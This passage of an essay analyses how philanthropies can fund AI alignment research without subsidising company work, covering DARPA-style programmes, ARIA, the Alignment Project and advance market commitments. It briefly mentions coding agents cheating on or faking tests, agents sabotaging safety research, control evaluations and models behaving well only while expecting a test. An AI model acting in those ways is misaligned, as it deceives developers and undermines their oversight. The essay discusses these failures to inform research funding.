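A grant officer can begin by asking whether a company indifferent to safety would build the same thing anyway. Such a company would probably build a monitor that catches coding agents faking test results, since customers will notice the broken code. It probably wouldn't build a test of whether an agent sabotages its developer's own safety research, because few customers would ever know. The answer is a guess, but engineers who work on products can guess better than safety researchers, who may never have seen a company's product plans.

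Job advertisements are some evidence of whether a company will do the research itself. A company that is already hiring for the same work will probably finish it within a year or two. By the earlier estimates, funding a team at that point would bring adoption forward by only about one to five months. The absence of advertisements is weaker evidence, because companies have become secretive and a title such as "alignment researcher" could cover almost anything.

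The officer should also ask whether the result will help with models that don't exist yet. Open Philanthropy applied a version of this test in its 2025 guide. In one research area, it asked for work on "competent violations", in which a model pursues a forbidden goal effectively over several steps or in varied situations. It excluded cases where a model merely misunderstands or makes things up, because it expected these failures to fade as models became more capable. An applicant who wants to reduce ordinary factual errors would struggle to pass this test.

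Companies adopt methods that work on current models, as noted earlier, so a funder who uses this question to look only for distant problems may end up backing another method like debate. Control evaluations avoid much of this difficulty because researchers can run them on today's agents and because they concern deliberate sabotage, which would matter more with more capable agents.

Finally, the officer can ask whether the project measures a failure or only improves average performance. An applicant with a new benchmark should report its correlation with capability. This need not cost much, because Desai and colleagues published their scores, so a researcher can run the new benchmark on some of the same models and compare the rankings. The officer should also check what a useless method would score. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks in Wang and colleagues' audit, a model labels records of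 agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of 21 real models.

The question about the indifferent company deserves the most weight because it is directly about whether the work would happen without philanthropic funding. A company may be about to build a project even if that project measures a real failure that will persist in future models.

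### What a $10 million grant displaces

Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a team that builds monitors for coding agents, and companies would have paid for 60 percent of the work within the year. The grant displaces $6 million of company money and pays for $4 million of new work, so each dollar of new work costs the foundation $2.50.

The size of the loss depends on what the companies do with the $6 million. If they spend a share *s* of it on other safety work that is equally valuable, the grant adds this much safety work in total, in millions of dollars:

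New safety work = 4 + 6s

The remaining 6 × (1 − s) goes to products and may speed up capabilities. In the table, a dollar of extra product spending does a fifth as much harm as a dollar of safety spending does good.

| Share of the saving spent on other safety work | New safety work | Extra product spending | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $10M | None | $10M |
| Half | $7M | $3M | $6.4M |
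| None | $4M | $6M | $2.8M |

If all the savings went to products and each dollar did 67 cents of harm, the grant would do no net good.

In the short run, a company's safety team would probably move on to its next problem, which puts the outcome near the top of the table. Over a few years, however, the company may set its whole safety budget according to how much trouble its models cause. The post *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* describes how safety work that prevents visible warning signs may then only replace the effort those signs would have provoked. It makes an exception for research that has little effect on warning signs, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment outright and work on verifying treaties.

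The $6 million isn't quite a total loss, since the grant still brings some of the work forward by a few months. Companies also save less if they repeat the work because they don't trust an outside team's code. The 60 percent figure matters more than either of these points, and it can only be an estimate. The grant displaces $3 million at 30 percent and $9 million at 90 percent.

### Grant terms that limit the subsidy

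If the foundation could tell in advance which work companies would pay for, it could spend $4 million instead of $10 million. The terms of a grant can bring its spending closer to $4 million.

The most direct grant condition is to fund only the work done before a product exists. In the monitoring example, the foundation could pay the team to find out which signs in an agent's reasoning predict tampering, assemble a set of test cases and release a prototype. Companies would then pay to connect the monitor to their own systems, speed it up and adjust its false-alarm rate for their customers. The foundation can release the money in stages and stop when a company's engineers could take over. The prototype might never be finished, so the foundation may want to pay for clear documentation and one independent trial before it stops.

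Grantees can also charge companies for services, such as adapting a monitor or testing an unreleased model. Charging helps show how much a company wants the work. If it would pay the full cost, the grant was probably unnecessary, and if it won't even pay for installation, it may not want the monitor enough to use it. But a nonprofit that depends on fees from the companies whose models it tests has a reason to please them. Limiting the share of its income that comes from any one company would reduce that pressure.

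A requirement to publish stops one company from keeping charity-funded results to itself, and it lets competitors, regulators and other researchers use them. It doesn't reduce the subsidy to companies, since every company that would have done the work saves money. Publication can also spread advances in capabilities. A funder worried about this could let a team publish its tests for deception but withhold a training method that improves models' general capabilities.

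An open licence allows anyone to use and change the team's code. Some open licences also require companies that distribute a modified version to share their changes. This would return part of the benefit to the public, but it may lead a company to avoid the code. The team could instead make its code free for researchers and charge frontier developers, which would recover some of the money but might delay the adoption the grant is meant to achieve. A funder should settle the licence before the work begins, because it also affects what happens if the grantee later becomes a company and wants to take the code with it.

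## Running a grant programme on the DARPA model

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds risky research for the US military. Like a philanthropic funder of alignment research, it backs work that companies consider too early and wants somebody else to take over the results. The US government created the agency in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. It spends roughly $4 billion a year through about a hundred programme managers. It has no laboratories of its own, so universities, companies and nonprofits do the work under contract.

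### How DARPA runs a programme

DARPA programme managers usually come from universities, companies or the armed forces and stay for three to five years. They propose programmes, persuade the agency's leaders to fund them, choose the teams and move money between teams as results come in. Arati Prabhakar, a former director, considers this authority a big part of why the model works, according to IFP's *Fund Organizations, Not Projects* (2022). The person who designs the research also controls the money, which IFP regards as common sense in business but unusual in government science. The short term adds urgency, though successors may care less about programmes they didn't start.

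Every programme begins with a written technical goal. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA in the 1970s, wrote a list of questions that managers still have to answer before they get funding. The table paraphrases the questions and gives invented answers for the monitor that reads a coding agent's reasoning.

| Heilmeier's question | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Catch coding agents that cheat on their tests |
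| How do people do it today, and what are the limits? | Engineers read a small sample of the agents' work |
| What is new, and why might it succeed? | A program reads all the agent's reasoning, where cheating often shows |
| Who cares, and what difference would success make? | Developers that sell coding agents, and customers who rely on the code |
| What are the risks? | Future agents may stop reasoning in readable text |
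| What will it cost, and how long will it take? | $5 million over five years |
| What are the midterm and final exams? | Midterm: catch 80 percent of planted cheating by agents the team has never seen. Final: do the same on a developer's own agents |

The team can sit the midterm exam alone, but it can't take the final one unless a developer lets it in.

DARPA managers usually split a programme into stages and drop teams that miss their targets. Suppose a quarter of the approaches to a problem can work, and a fair trial of each costs $5 million. A foundation with $20 million could fund four teams to the end, with a 68 percent chance of including at least one workable approach. It could instead pay eight teams $1 million each, test them, and give another $4 million to each team that passes. If 80 percent of workable approaches and 20 percent of the others pass, the foundation will spend $19.2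 million on average and have an 83 percent chance of funding at least one workable approach to the end.

The gain depends on how well the test identifies good teams. If the test passed 35 percent of teams regardless of merit, the cost would stay the same but the chance would fall to 52 percent, which is worse than having no test. This is a serious problem in alignment research, where a team could pass a badly chosen milestone by switching to a newer model.

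### Which fields the model suits

Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and Kearney (2019) argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that the model suits research when the work serves a definite mission, the technology is at the start of its S-curve, and good ideas have trouble reaching the people who could use them. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits.

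AI control fitted this description well in late 2023, with one founding paper and a measurable goal. Agent foundations had a mission but no measure of performance that a manager could use to set targets. RLHF was too mature by 2022, when OpenAI was already using it on models for customers. It is less clear how easily ideas reach AI companies. Researchers move readily between nonprofits and developers, which helps, but a manager can't see what the companies keep secret.

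The best evidence on the model comes from ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version, which made its first grants in 2009. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney compared the proposals it chose with those it would have chosen on reviewers' scores alone. Its programme directors preferred proposals on which experts disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer was enthusiastic. Their discretion therefore led the agency to take more risks, although the comparison doesn't show whether the riskier projects succeeded.

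*Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) followed 25 start-ups that won ARPA-E money in 2010. These companies patented more than both rejected applicants and other clean-energy start-ups. They also did better in business than the rejected applicants, but no better than the other start-ups, and the researchers concluded that the agency hadn't fully bridged the gap between invention and market for its companies. The sample is small and covers only one year's grants, but the results suggest that the model is better at producing inventions than at getting people to use them.

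### A phone assistant and a noisy robot

Apple's voice assistant, Siri, grew partly out of a DARPA programme to build software that could learn to help a busy commander. In 2003 the agency chose SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, to lead a project called CALO (Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes). The project ran for five years, involved about 300 researchers at more than 20 institutions, and is usually estimated to have cost about $150 million.

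SRI set up Siri as a separate company around the end of 2007, which raised about $24 million from venture capitalists and released an iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later, reportedly for about $200 million, and built the assistant into the iPhone 4S in October 2011. The technology took about seven years to go from the first contract to a product, and investors paid for the last two or three. SRI could start the company because US law generally lets nonprofit contractors keep the rights to inventions they make with federal money.

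DARPA deserves only part of the credit for Siri. The founders also drew on other work at SRI, and a voice assistant needed fast mobile networks and a popular smartphone, which neither SRI nor DARPA supplied. Several companies were already working on voice search, so some assistant would probably have appeared within a few years anyway.

DARPA was less successful with a walking robot. In 2010 it gave the robotics company Boston Dynamics a $32 million contract for the Legged Squad Support System, a four-legged machine meant to carry 400 pounds of equipment behind a squad of Marines. The robot could cross rough ground and follow a person without a driver, and Marines tried it on exercises in Hawaii in 2014. By the end of 2015 the Marine Corps had shelved it because its loud petrol engine would have given away their position. The Marines had been the intended users from the start, so an early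 test of the engine's noise might have saved much of the money.

A third common outcome is that the technology works but spreads slowly. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) used formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by hired hackers. But the effort of writing proofs grew steeply with the size of the system, which limited the method to small programs.

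### Finding a first user

DARPA is part of the US Department of Defense, which can buy a prototype for the armed forces before any private market exists. A foundation has no such customer, and the companies that could use its results may not want them, since a monitor that catches a model cheating may delay the model's release. ARPA-E is the closer comparison, because the Department of Energy buys little of the technology it funds. Getting results adopted has proved hard in alignment too. The nonprofit Resolution argued at its launch that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how developers train their largest models. Resolution was making the case for a bigger organisation, but the record of research on debate and agent foundations supports its claim.

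A foundation could ask a frontier developer to assign an engineer to the programme and to promise access to its models for the final test. The developer could do both with little effort, so a refusal would suggest that it has little interest in using the work. The engineer might also steer the work towards the developer's product, in which case the grant would subsidise that product.

A government testing body is another candidate. The UK AI Security Institute has access to leading models and regularly tests them, so it could use a new evaluation method within weeks. This wouldn't count as adoption by a company, but it would be evidence that the method works outside the lab that invented it.

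Businesses that buy AI agents could also be first users. A bank that runs coding agents on its own systems suffers much of the harm if they cheat, and it can ask suppliers for a monitor or install one itself. Buyers can fill this role only for failures that harm them. No bank would pay to find out whether a model sabotages its developer's safety research, so only a developer, a government or a charity can be the first user for such problems.

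### Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body modelled on DARPA, has funded AI safety research this way since 2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, previously led DARPA's HACMS programme.

David Dalrymple, the first programme director, set out to show that AI could run things like power grids under mathematical safety guarantees. A "gatekeeper" would check each AI system against a model of the world and an agreed limit on risk. He hoped successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to allow powerful AI only with such gatekeepers. One group of teams would build the mathematical tools, a nonprofit would get £18 million to train AI systems to use them, and other teams would test the results in industry.

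ARIA cancelled the £18 million strand in November 2025, when applications were about to close. It had already funded teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary progress at AI companies to supply many of the same capabilities soon. By that forecast, companies would do the work themselves so soon that a grant could no longer speed it up much. ARIA's technology chief asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive at the time agreed. ARIA moved the money to the tools.

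In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects in industry and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, explains that the original plan had assumed companies might not release dangerous, dual-use AI openly, and that events had proved this wrong. Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced him. In a revised plan from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann added that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead.

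Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each result. ARIA may make no awards in some rounds. In an earlier call, it judged applicants on whether they could carry their work through to large-scale use, which depends on finding a first user.

The programme still has no guaranteed customer for its tools. Dalrymple thinks AI companies will want them because they need hard new tasks for training models, and a model can't fake a proof as easily as it can exploit a weak test. If he is right, adoption could come quickly. But a company indifferent to safety would want the same training tasks, so the tools may also speed up capabilities. One of Ammann's open questions is how to keep the open-source tools going after 2027.

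In two years ARIA cancelled one of its three strands, redirected another and gave up its original political aim. The agency can hardly be blamed for failing to predict AI progress that surprised most forecasters, and it stopped before it had spent the £18 million. A grantmaker that had promised the same sum for three years would have found it much harder to stop.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, follows the DARPA model less closely. Governments, companies and charities fund it jointly, including the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and passed the full proposals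 to expert reviewers and a board. Sixty projects received about £27 million in total, an average of about £450,000 each.

The project funds work in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other fields rather than setting one technical goal. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control.

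Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. They will also examine whether a related change makes training faster and models better. Any AI company would pay to know that, so this part of the grant may be a product subsidy, though their attempt to steer training towards aligned solutions probably isn't.

Spreading money this widely suits a field in which nobody knows which agenda will work, and it reduces reliance on a single manager's judgment. It also leaves nobody responsible for turning sixty separate results into something a developer can use. Grantees get some help that resembles DARPA's, including computing power and advice from UK AISI's alignment researchers, and private investors may back commercial results. The companies among the backers, including OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, have a reason to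 watch the results, but nothing in the arrangement commits any company to use them.

UK AISI had promised a second round of the project for the summer of 2026, but it closed applications instead. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme that year as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving and other members of the team that ran the project had already left to found Resolution, and their departure may have contributed to the change. A programme that depends on a few skilled people can falter when they leave. DARPA reduces this risk by planning for departures.

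### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* seeks "philanthropic founders", instead of research proposals, to build institutions that markets won't provide. It points out that aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing like them until recently. Coefficient pays scouts to find founders and offers a bounty for successful referrals. Each idea in its *Build something important*, a list for founders, has a grantmaker who wants to fund it, much as each DARPA programme has a manager.

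Coefficient Giving had already tried this on a smaller scale. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* describes how its staff define a missing project, recruit somebody to lead it, and persuade that person to take the money. They reshape the project around the founder's strengths, so the founder has more say over the goal than a DARPA contractor would.

Some of these projects don't need AI companies to adopt them. An organisation that investigates AI accidents can publish its findings whether or not a company likes them. But the router software on Coefficient's earlier list of gaps, which would help companies block attempts to steal a model's weights, would be useless unless developers installed it.

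Coefficient Giving can move as fast as DARPA or faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute under the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation. It has been less willing than DARPA to tie money to results. Of its $160 million for Resolution, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those conditions would keep Coefficient from paying for growth that doesn't happen, but not from paying for research that doesn't work. Whether research works is harder to judge in alignment theory than in robotics.

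Moving quickly also requires people who can assess and start projects. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* warns that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but that very few people can vet projects or recruit founders. Coefficient had an interest in making this argument because it was hiring, but a model that relies on expert managers will still struggle in a field with so few of them.

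### What a funder can copy and what it can't

A foundation can easily copy most of DARPA's internal rules. It can give one knowledgeable person a budget, a fixed term and the right to choose teams against the reviewers' advice. Private donors don't answer to voters, so they ought to find this easier than a government does. Stuart Buck, director of the Good Science Project, a charity that studies research funding, doubts that they use this freedom much. In Faster, Please!'s *Funding outside the box*, he argues that wealthy donors want praise from their peers and tend to give to the same famous universities. A board that wants a manager to take risks has to agree in advance not to punish failures.

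The foundation should also copy the written goal and the exams, with one change. DARPA can usually assume that a problem will stay unsolved unless somebody works on it. In AI, the next general model may solve it without any targeted work, as ARIA found. At each stage the manager should therefore test an ordinary new model without the funded method and end the programme if that model does nearly as well as the method.

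Fixed terms for programme managers need more care than at DARPA, because the few large AI developers are the obvious next employers for anyone qualified to do the job. A manager who hopes to work for one of them may avoid projects that would embarrass it. The foundation could require a gap before such a move, but this would put off some good candidates.

A philanthropic funder can't copy DARPA's relationship with a buyer in the same department. The best substitute is to settle who the first user will be before paying for the expensive stage. In the staged example above, each team's first $1 million could go to research that nobody has yet agreed to use. The next $4 million could depend on a developer, a government institute or a business agreeing in writing to try the result on its own systems and to name the faults that would make it refuse, much as the Marines could have warned DARPA about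 the noise.

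## Promising in advance to buy results

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy or subsidise a product that meets a set specification, if someone develops it. The funder chooses the result and the price, and developers pay for the work themselves. This gives developers a stronger reason to invest than a first user's written agreement to try a prototype. Such an agreement carries little risk for the user, but few developers would invest millions because of it.

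### The hold-up problem

Suppose a company is considering spending $100 million to develop a vaccine for a disease of poor countries. Each dose would cost $2 to make and the company expects to sell 50 million, so it needs a price of at least $4 to break even. But once it has spent the $100 million, it does better selling at $2.10 than not selling. The buyer knows this and can force the price down, perhaps with public opinion on its side. A company that foresees this won't develop the vaccine, even if the buyer would have paid $4. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

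The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 to help fight diseases such as malaria. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains how the parts fit together. In the example above, donors would sign a contract before the company spends anything, so nobody could reopen the price later. The contract would set out what the vaccine must do but not how to make it. Donors would pay an extra $4 on each of the first 25 million doses, which repays the $100 million. In return, the company would charge countries no more than $2 for any dose, so the donors' money wouldn't just pay for a monopoly.

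Countries usually pay a small part of the price themselves, which tests whether they want the product. If genetic engineering wiped out malarial mosquitoes before a malaria vaccine was ready, countries wouldn't order the vaccine and donors would owe nothing.

A subsidy per dose gives a sole supplier little reason to build a large factory. The company can collect the whole fund with a small one, and a larger one would only bring in the money sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore tie each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises to build. The best design also depends on how close the product is to completion, according to *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022). The promise has to pay for research if a vaccine is far off, but mainly for factories if it is nearly ready.

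Because the funder pays only for success, the developer's investors bear the cost of failure. Ho and Taylor (2021), in *Using Advance Market Commitments for Public Purpose Technology Development*, contrast this with the US government's 2009 loan of $500 million to Solyndra, a solar company that later defaulted. If the government had instead promised to buy suitable panels, Solyndra would have had to borrow privately. Kremer and colleagues nevertheless see commitments as a supplement to research grants.

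### The pneumococcal vaccine

The World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries in the mid-2000s. In 2007 Britain, Italy, Canada, Russia and Norway pledged $1.45 billion towards a vaccine, and the Gates Foundation added $50 million. Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, launched the commitment in 2009 for 73 countries.

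Companies competed for ten-year contracts to supply the vaccine at no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year would earn 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. Gavi paid this out as an extra $3.50 a dose, so the company received $7 a dose until the money ran out, after about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the contract. Countries paid about 20 cents a dose.

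GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year and later promised more. By 2016, 60 of the 73 countries were using the vaccine and Gavi was distributing more than 160 million doses a year.

To estimate the effect of the commitment, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's pace, about 67 million fewer children would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. The comparison uses only one other vaccine and was made by economists who had helped to design the commitment. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside review, recommended further checks on the estimates. An earlier evaluation for Gavi also found faster uptake than for rotavirus, but attributed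 this partly to other programmes and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization.

*How to start an advance market commitment* (2024), a guide by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe in Works in Progress, credits the commitment with saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Kremer and colleagues attribute those lives to the vaccine itself, and say they "lack a valid counterfactual" for the commitment. The rotavirus comparison allows a rough estimate of the commitment's share. The 67 million children are a little less than half of the more than 150 million who received the vaccine, so the commitment would account for perhaps 300,000 of the lives if each child benefited equally.

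Kremer and colleagues also argue that even a small chance of faster adoption would have justified the commitment, since the vaccine saved a year of healthy life for only $83. This is a good argument for buying the vaccine but a weaker one for committing to buy it in advance, because donors could have spent the same $1.5 billion on ordinary purchases.

The commitment's effect on research is the most doubtful. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) argues in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment* (2020) that donors chose the wrong disease for encouraging research. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price. It didn't cover all the strains common in those countries, but vaccines that did were already in late trials when donors made their pledge. Gavi's chief executive claimed some credit for the newer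 vaccines, and an MSF official replied in Development Today that this was "simply not true". The evaluators who reviewed the whole pilot for Gavi found no evidence that it had sped up research on products already in development, though they credited it with encouraging cheaper multi-dose vials.

MSF also objects to the price. GSK and Pfizer received $1.238 billion, or 82 percent of the fund, and MSF thinks they would have accepted less if the fund's designers had known more about the companies' costs. Despite the subsidy, shortages between 2012 and 2014 delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries. In 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply the vaccine at $2 a dose (Gavi 2020). Two days after it signed, donors moved the remaining money to a fund for Covid-19 vaccines (Usher 2020, *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender*).

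Kremer and colleagues reply that companies may need to be paid more than their manufacturing costs to take part, and that losing them would have been far worse than overpaying. They compared the $3.50 price with a price of $2. If the money saved could have bought a year of healthy life elsewhere for $1,638, the lower price was better only if the risk of the companies refusing it was below 1.5 percent. If a year could have been bought for $150, the lower price was better at any risk up to 25 percent. Donors who can buy years of healthy life very cheaply elsewhere should therefore bargain harder. Kremer and colleagues also concede that at least one of the companies would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

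### Buying carbon removal

Frontier, which Stripe helps to run, applied the idea to a product that hardly existed. In 2022 it promised $925 million from Stripe, Alphabet, Meta and others to remove carbon dioxide from the air. It specified removal that lasts more than 1,000 years and could eventually cost less than $100 a ton.

No supplier could meet that price, so Frontier pays more for early tons from companies that might reach it. Small companies get about $500,000 in advance, but most of the money goes into contracts that pay on delivery, which suppliers can show to a bank when they need a loan. Ransohoff recalls an economist advising Frontier asking, "Is this even an AMC?" Frontier's staff have to judge which companies will be able to sell cheaply, a job much like a grantmaker's.

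By October 2026 Frontier had contracted to buy about 1.84 million tons of carbon removal for $679 million, an average of $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tons, or 5 percent. In a survey at the end of 2023, 71 percent of the founders Frontier had recently paid in advance said its launch had played a role in their decision to start a company. The founders had some reason to give a customer favorable answers, but the survey was anonymous, and the world had spent only about $30 million on carbon removal before Frontier launched.

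Ransohoff worried that Frontier could become "a bridge to nowhere" if governments never create a lasting market. In June 2026 Frontier's backers, now including Anthropic, added $915 million. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) explains that new deals must include a credible account of who will pay once Frontier's contracts end.

### How large the promise has to be

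A developer will try only if the payoff, multiplied by the chance of winning it, at least covers the cost of trying:

p × V ≥ C

Here p is the chance of success, V the payoff after the costs of making and selling the product, and C the cost of development. If a project costs $20 million and has a 25 percent chance of success, V has to be above $80 million. If the payoff comes five years after the spending and the developer discounts at 10 percent a year, V has to be above about $129 million.

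Competition raises the figure further. Suppose four teams each spend $20 million, each has an independent 25 percent chance of success, and the winners share the payoff equally. The chance that at least one succeeds is 68 percent, so each team can expect 17 percent of the payoff. Ignoring the delay, the fund must be about $117 million to attract all four. The US government dealt with this problem in 2020 by guaranteeing orders for 900 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, so companies could expect some sales even if a rival finished first.

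On average the funder would pay out $80 million, the same as four grants of $20 million would cost. It pays nothing if every team fails, and it doesn't have to choose the teams. But it has to keep $117 million available for years, and teams that dislike risk will want more. A nonprofit laboratory with no savings can't take part unless somebody lends it the $20 million.

The funder also needs an upper limit on the payoff. If a tool prevents $10 million of harm a year and companies would have built it two years later anyway, its early arrival is worth $20 million. An $80 million payoff would make sense only if the tool prevented at least $40 million of harm a year.

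### What a funder could specify in alignment

Ransohoff's guide recommends a commitment when developers hesitate because they doubt anyone will pay enough. The funder should be able to describe the finished product without knowing who will make it, and the product should still need support after it is invented. Ho and Taylor add that the basic research should already exist and that several competitors should be able to try. The specifications in this table are invented.

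| Product | Possible specification | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware for AI servers | Hired attackers with physical access fail to copy a model's weights in 90 days, and the model runs at most 5 percent slower | A real attacker uses a method the testers didn't try |
| Outside audit service | Auditors with no ties to the developer test a model for 500 hours and publish their findings | The auditors spend the hours badly |
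| Tool that finds planted faults | The tool detects 80 percent of the faults that an independent team has hidden in models, with false alarms on at most 5 percent of clean ones | Faults that arise naturally look different |
| Proof that a model is aligned | None that experts would agree on | A model behaves well only while it expects a test |

A promise to buy results in advance best suits the tool that finds planted faults, because the people who hid the faults know the right answers. It is least suited to a proof of alignment, because a mathematical proof can show only that a system meets a written specification, and nobody has written one for "does what its users intend". Writing one would require solving much of the problem first. A funder could instead promise to buy partial results, as Frontier does, but would then have to judge which ones lead towards the goal.

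A funder can end up paying for a tool that meets even the clearest specification but is too unreliable for engineers to bother with. Suppose auditors use the planted-fault tool on 1,000 real models, ten of which have a hidden fault. It would catch eight of them and raise about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Asking users to pay part of the price would expose the problem, because they would stop ordering the tool.

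### Gaming the specification

A developer could train its tool to recognise the traces left by a particular method of planting faults. The tool would then pass the test without being able to find other faults. The funder can make this harder by having several teams plant faults in different ways, keeping the final test secret, and holding back part of the money for a new test each year.

Companies may also try to influence the specification. Kremer and colleagues expect strong lobbying when a product is nearly ready, as each company tries to include its own approach and exclude its rivals'. They suggest having separate groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money. Ho and Taylor recommend a consortium of companies and government agencies, partly to keep industry from capturing the process, but a consortium with so many suppliers as members seems unlikely to prevent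 that.

Ho and Taylor propose a better approach for fields that change quickly, in which the buyer promises a total sum and revises the specification and price each year. AI changes quickly enough to need this. But if the buyer can lower the price every year, the developer again has to fear that its investment will become worthless after it is made. The contract could fix a minimum price and let an independent panel change only the test.

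### Who would buy, and what companies would do anyway

Donors subsidised the pneumococcal vaccine because its users were poor. The obvious users of alignment tools are among the richest companies in the world, so subsidising their purchases would be hard to defend. Government testing institutes, independent auditors and university laboratories are better candidates for a subsidy, since they may want a fault-finding tool but be unable to afford it. Laws requiring companies to commission audits could later create an ordinary market for audit services.

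Leading AI developers could make the promise themselves. In the earlier example, none of five developers would pay alone for a $10 million method with a one in four chance of being worth $20 million to each of them five years later. If each signed a contract to pay $13 million if the method worked, the $65 million total would be just enough to make the risk worthwhile for an outside team, and each developer would still gain $7 million. A charity could pay for the lawyers and the testing. Getting all five to sign would be difficult, because a developer that stays out may get the method free. Frontier approached nearly 100 companies before its launch, and most weren't interested.

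A commitment can also end up subsidizing a product that is already in development. An interviewee in Statecraft's *How to Shape a Market* explains that commitments are meant for products that may never be very lucrative. If a product would be lucrative, some company is probably already working on it and is likely to be the first to collect. GSK and Pfizer collected most of the pneumococcal fund for vaccines they had begun developing before the fund existed.

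Kremer and colleagues defend commitments to buy nearly finished products mainly by arguing that companies would otherwise build too little capacity. This argument is much weaker for alignment software, because a company can copy a program for almost nothing. It still applies to secure hardware, which needs factories, and to audits, which need trained people. For software, a funder should promise money only for results that still look distant, and can also require a tool to beat whatever developers are using on the day of the test.

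The case for promising to buy secure hardware depends on what the hardware is for. Developers already have good reason to stop thieves from copying their models, so charitable money for that would probably pay for work they want anyway. They have much less reason to build hardware that lets foreign inspectors check what a data centre has been computing, which an international treaty might require. A promise to buy that hardware would be far less likely to subsidise something developers already want, but if governments never sign such a treaty, nobody will buy it after the charity's money runs out.

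### Proposals so far

No advance market commitment for AI safety appears to exist as of October 2026. Ho and Taylor discuss quantum computing, carbon capture and roads for self-driving cars, but not AI safety. (Ho worked on quantum computing at Google, which stood to gain from one of their proposals.) A document from PECC, a forum on economic policy around the Pacific, calls for "market-shaping policies" to help AI auditing and oversight tools mature, but doesn't propose a commitment. The most direct reference is under the Effective Altruism Forum post *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, where a commenter mentions a group thinking about a commitment for AI safety credits.

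The difficulty of writing a specification probably explains much of this. Staffing may be another obstacle. Ransohoff thinks a shortage of good teams, not of money, limits the number of commitments, and Frontier needed about sixteen people to run one. Kremer and colleagues suggest that funders could offer several smaller commitments at once. Offering a few million dollars for the best planted-fault tool would be enough to show whether developers respond and how they try to cheat.

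### Prizes and payment afterwards

A prize is a single payment for meeting a specification. Britain offered prizes from 1714 for a way to calculate longitude at sea to within one degree. Ransohoff recommends a prize or a patent over a commitment to buy when a product will spread by itself once invented. This may be true of many alignment tools, since software is easy to copy. But a prize gives the winner no reason to help anyone use the result, so the funder could hold back half the money until a frontier developer adopts it.

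In retrospective funding, a funder pays for work that has already proved valuable, without having specified it beforehand. This suits research such as interpretability, where nobody could have described the useful result in advance, and it leaves no specification to game. But it brings back the hold-up problem, because a funder that has promised no particular sum can decide afterwards to pay very little. Researchers would need to see the funder pay others generously before they risked their own savings, and most would still need someone to cover their salaries in the meantime.

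## Taking equity and handing over to private investors

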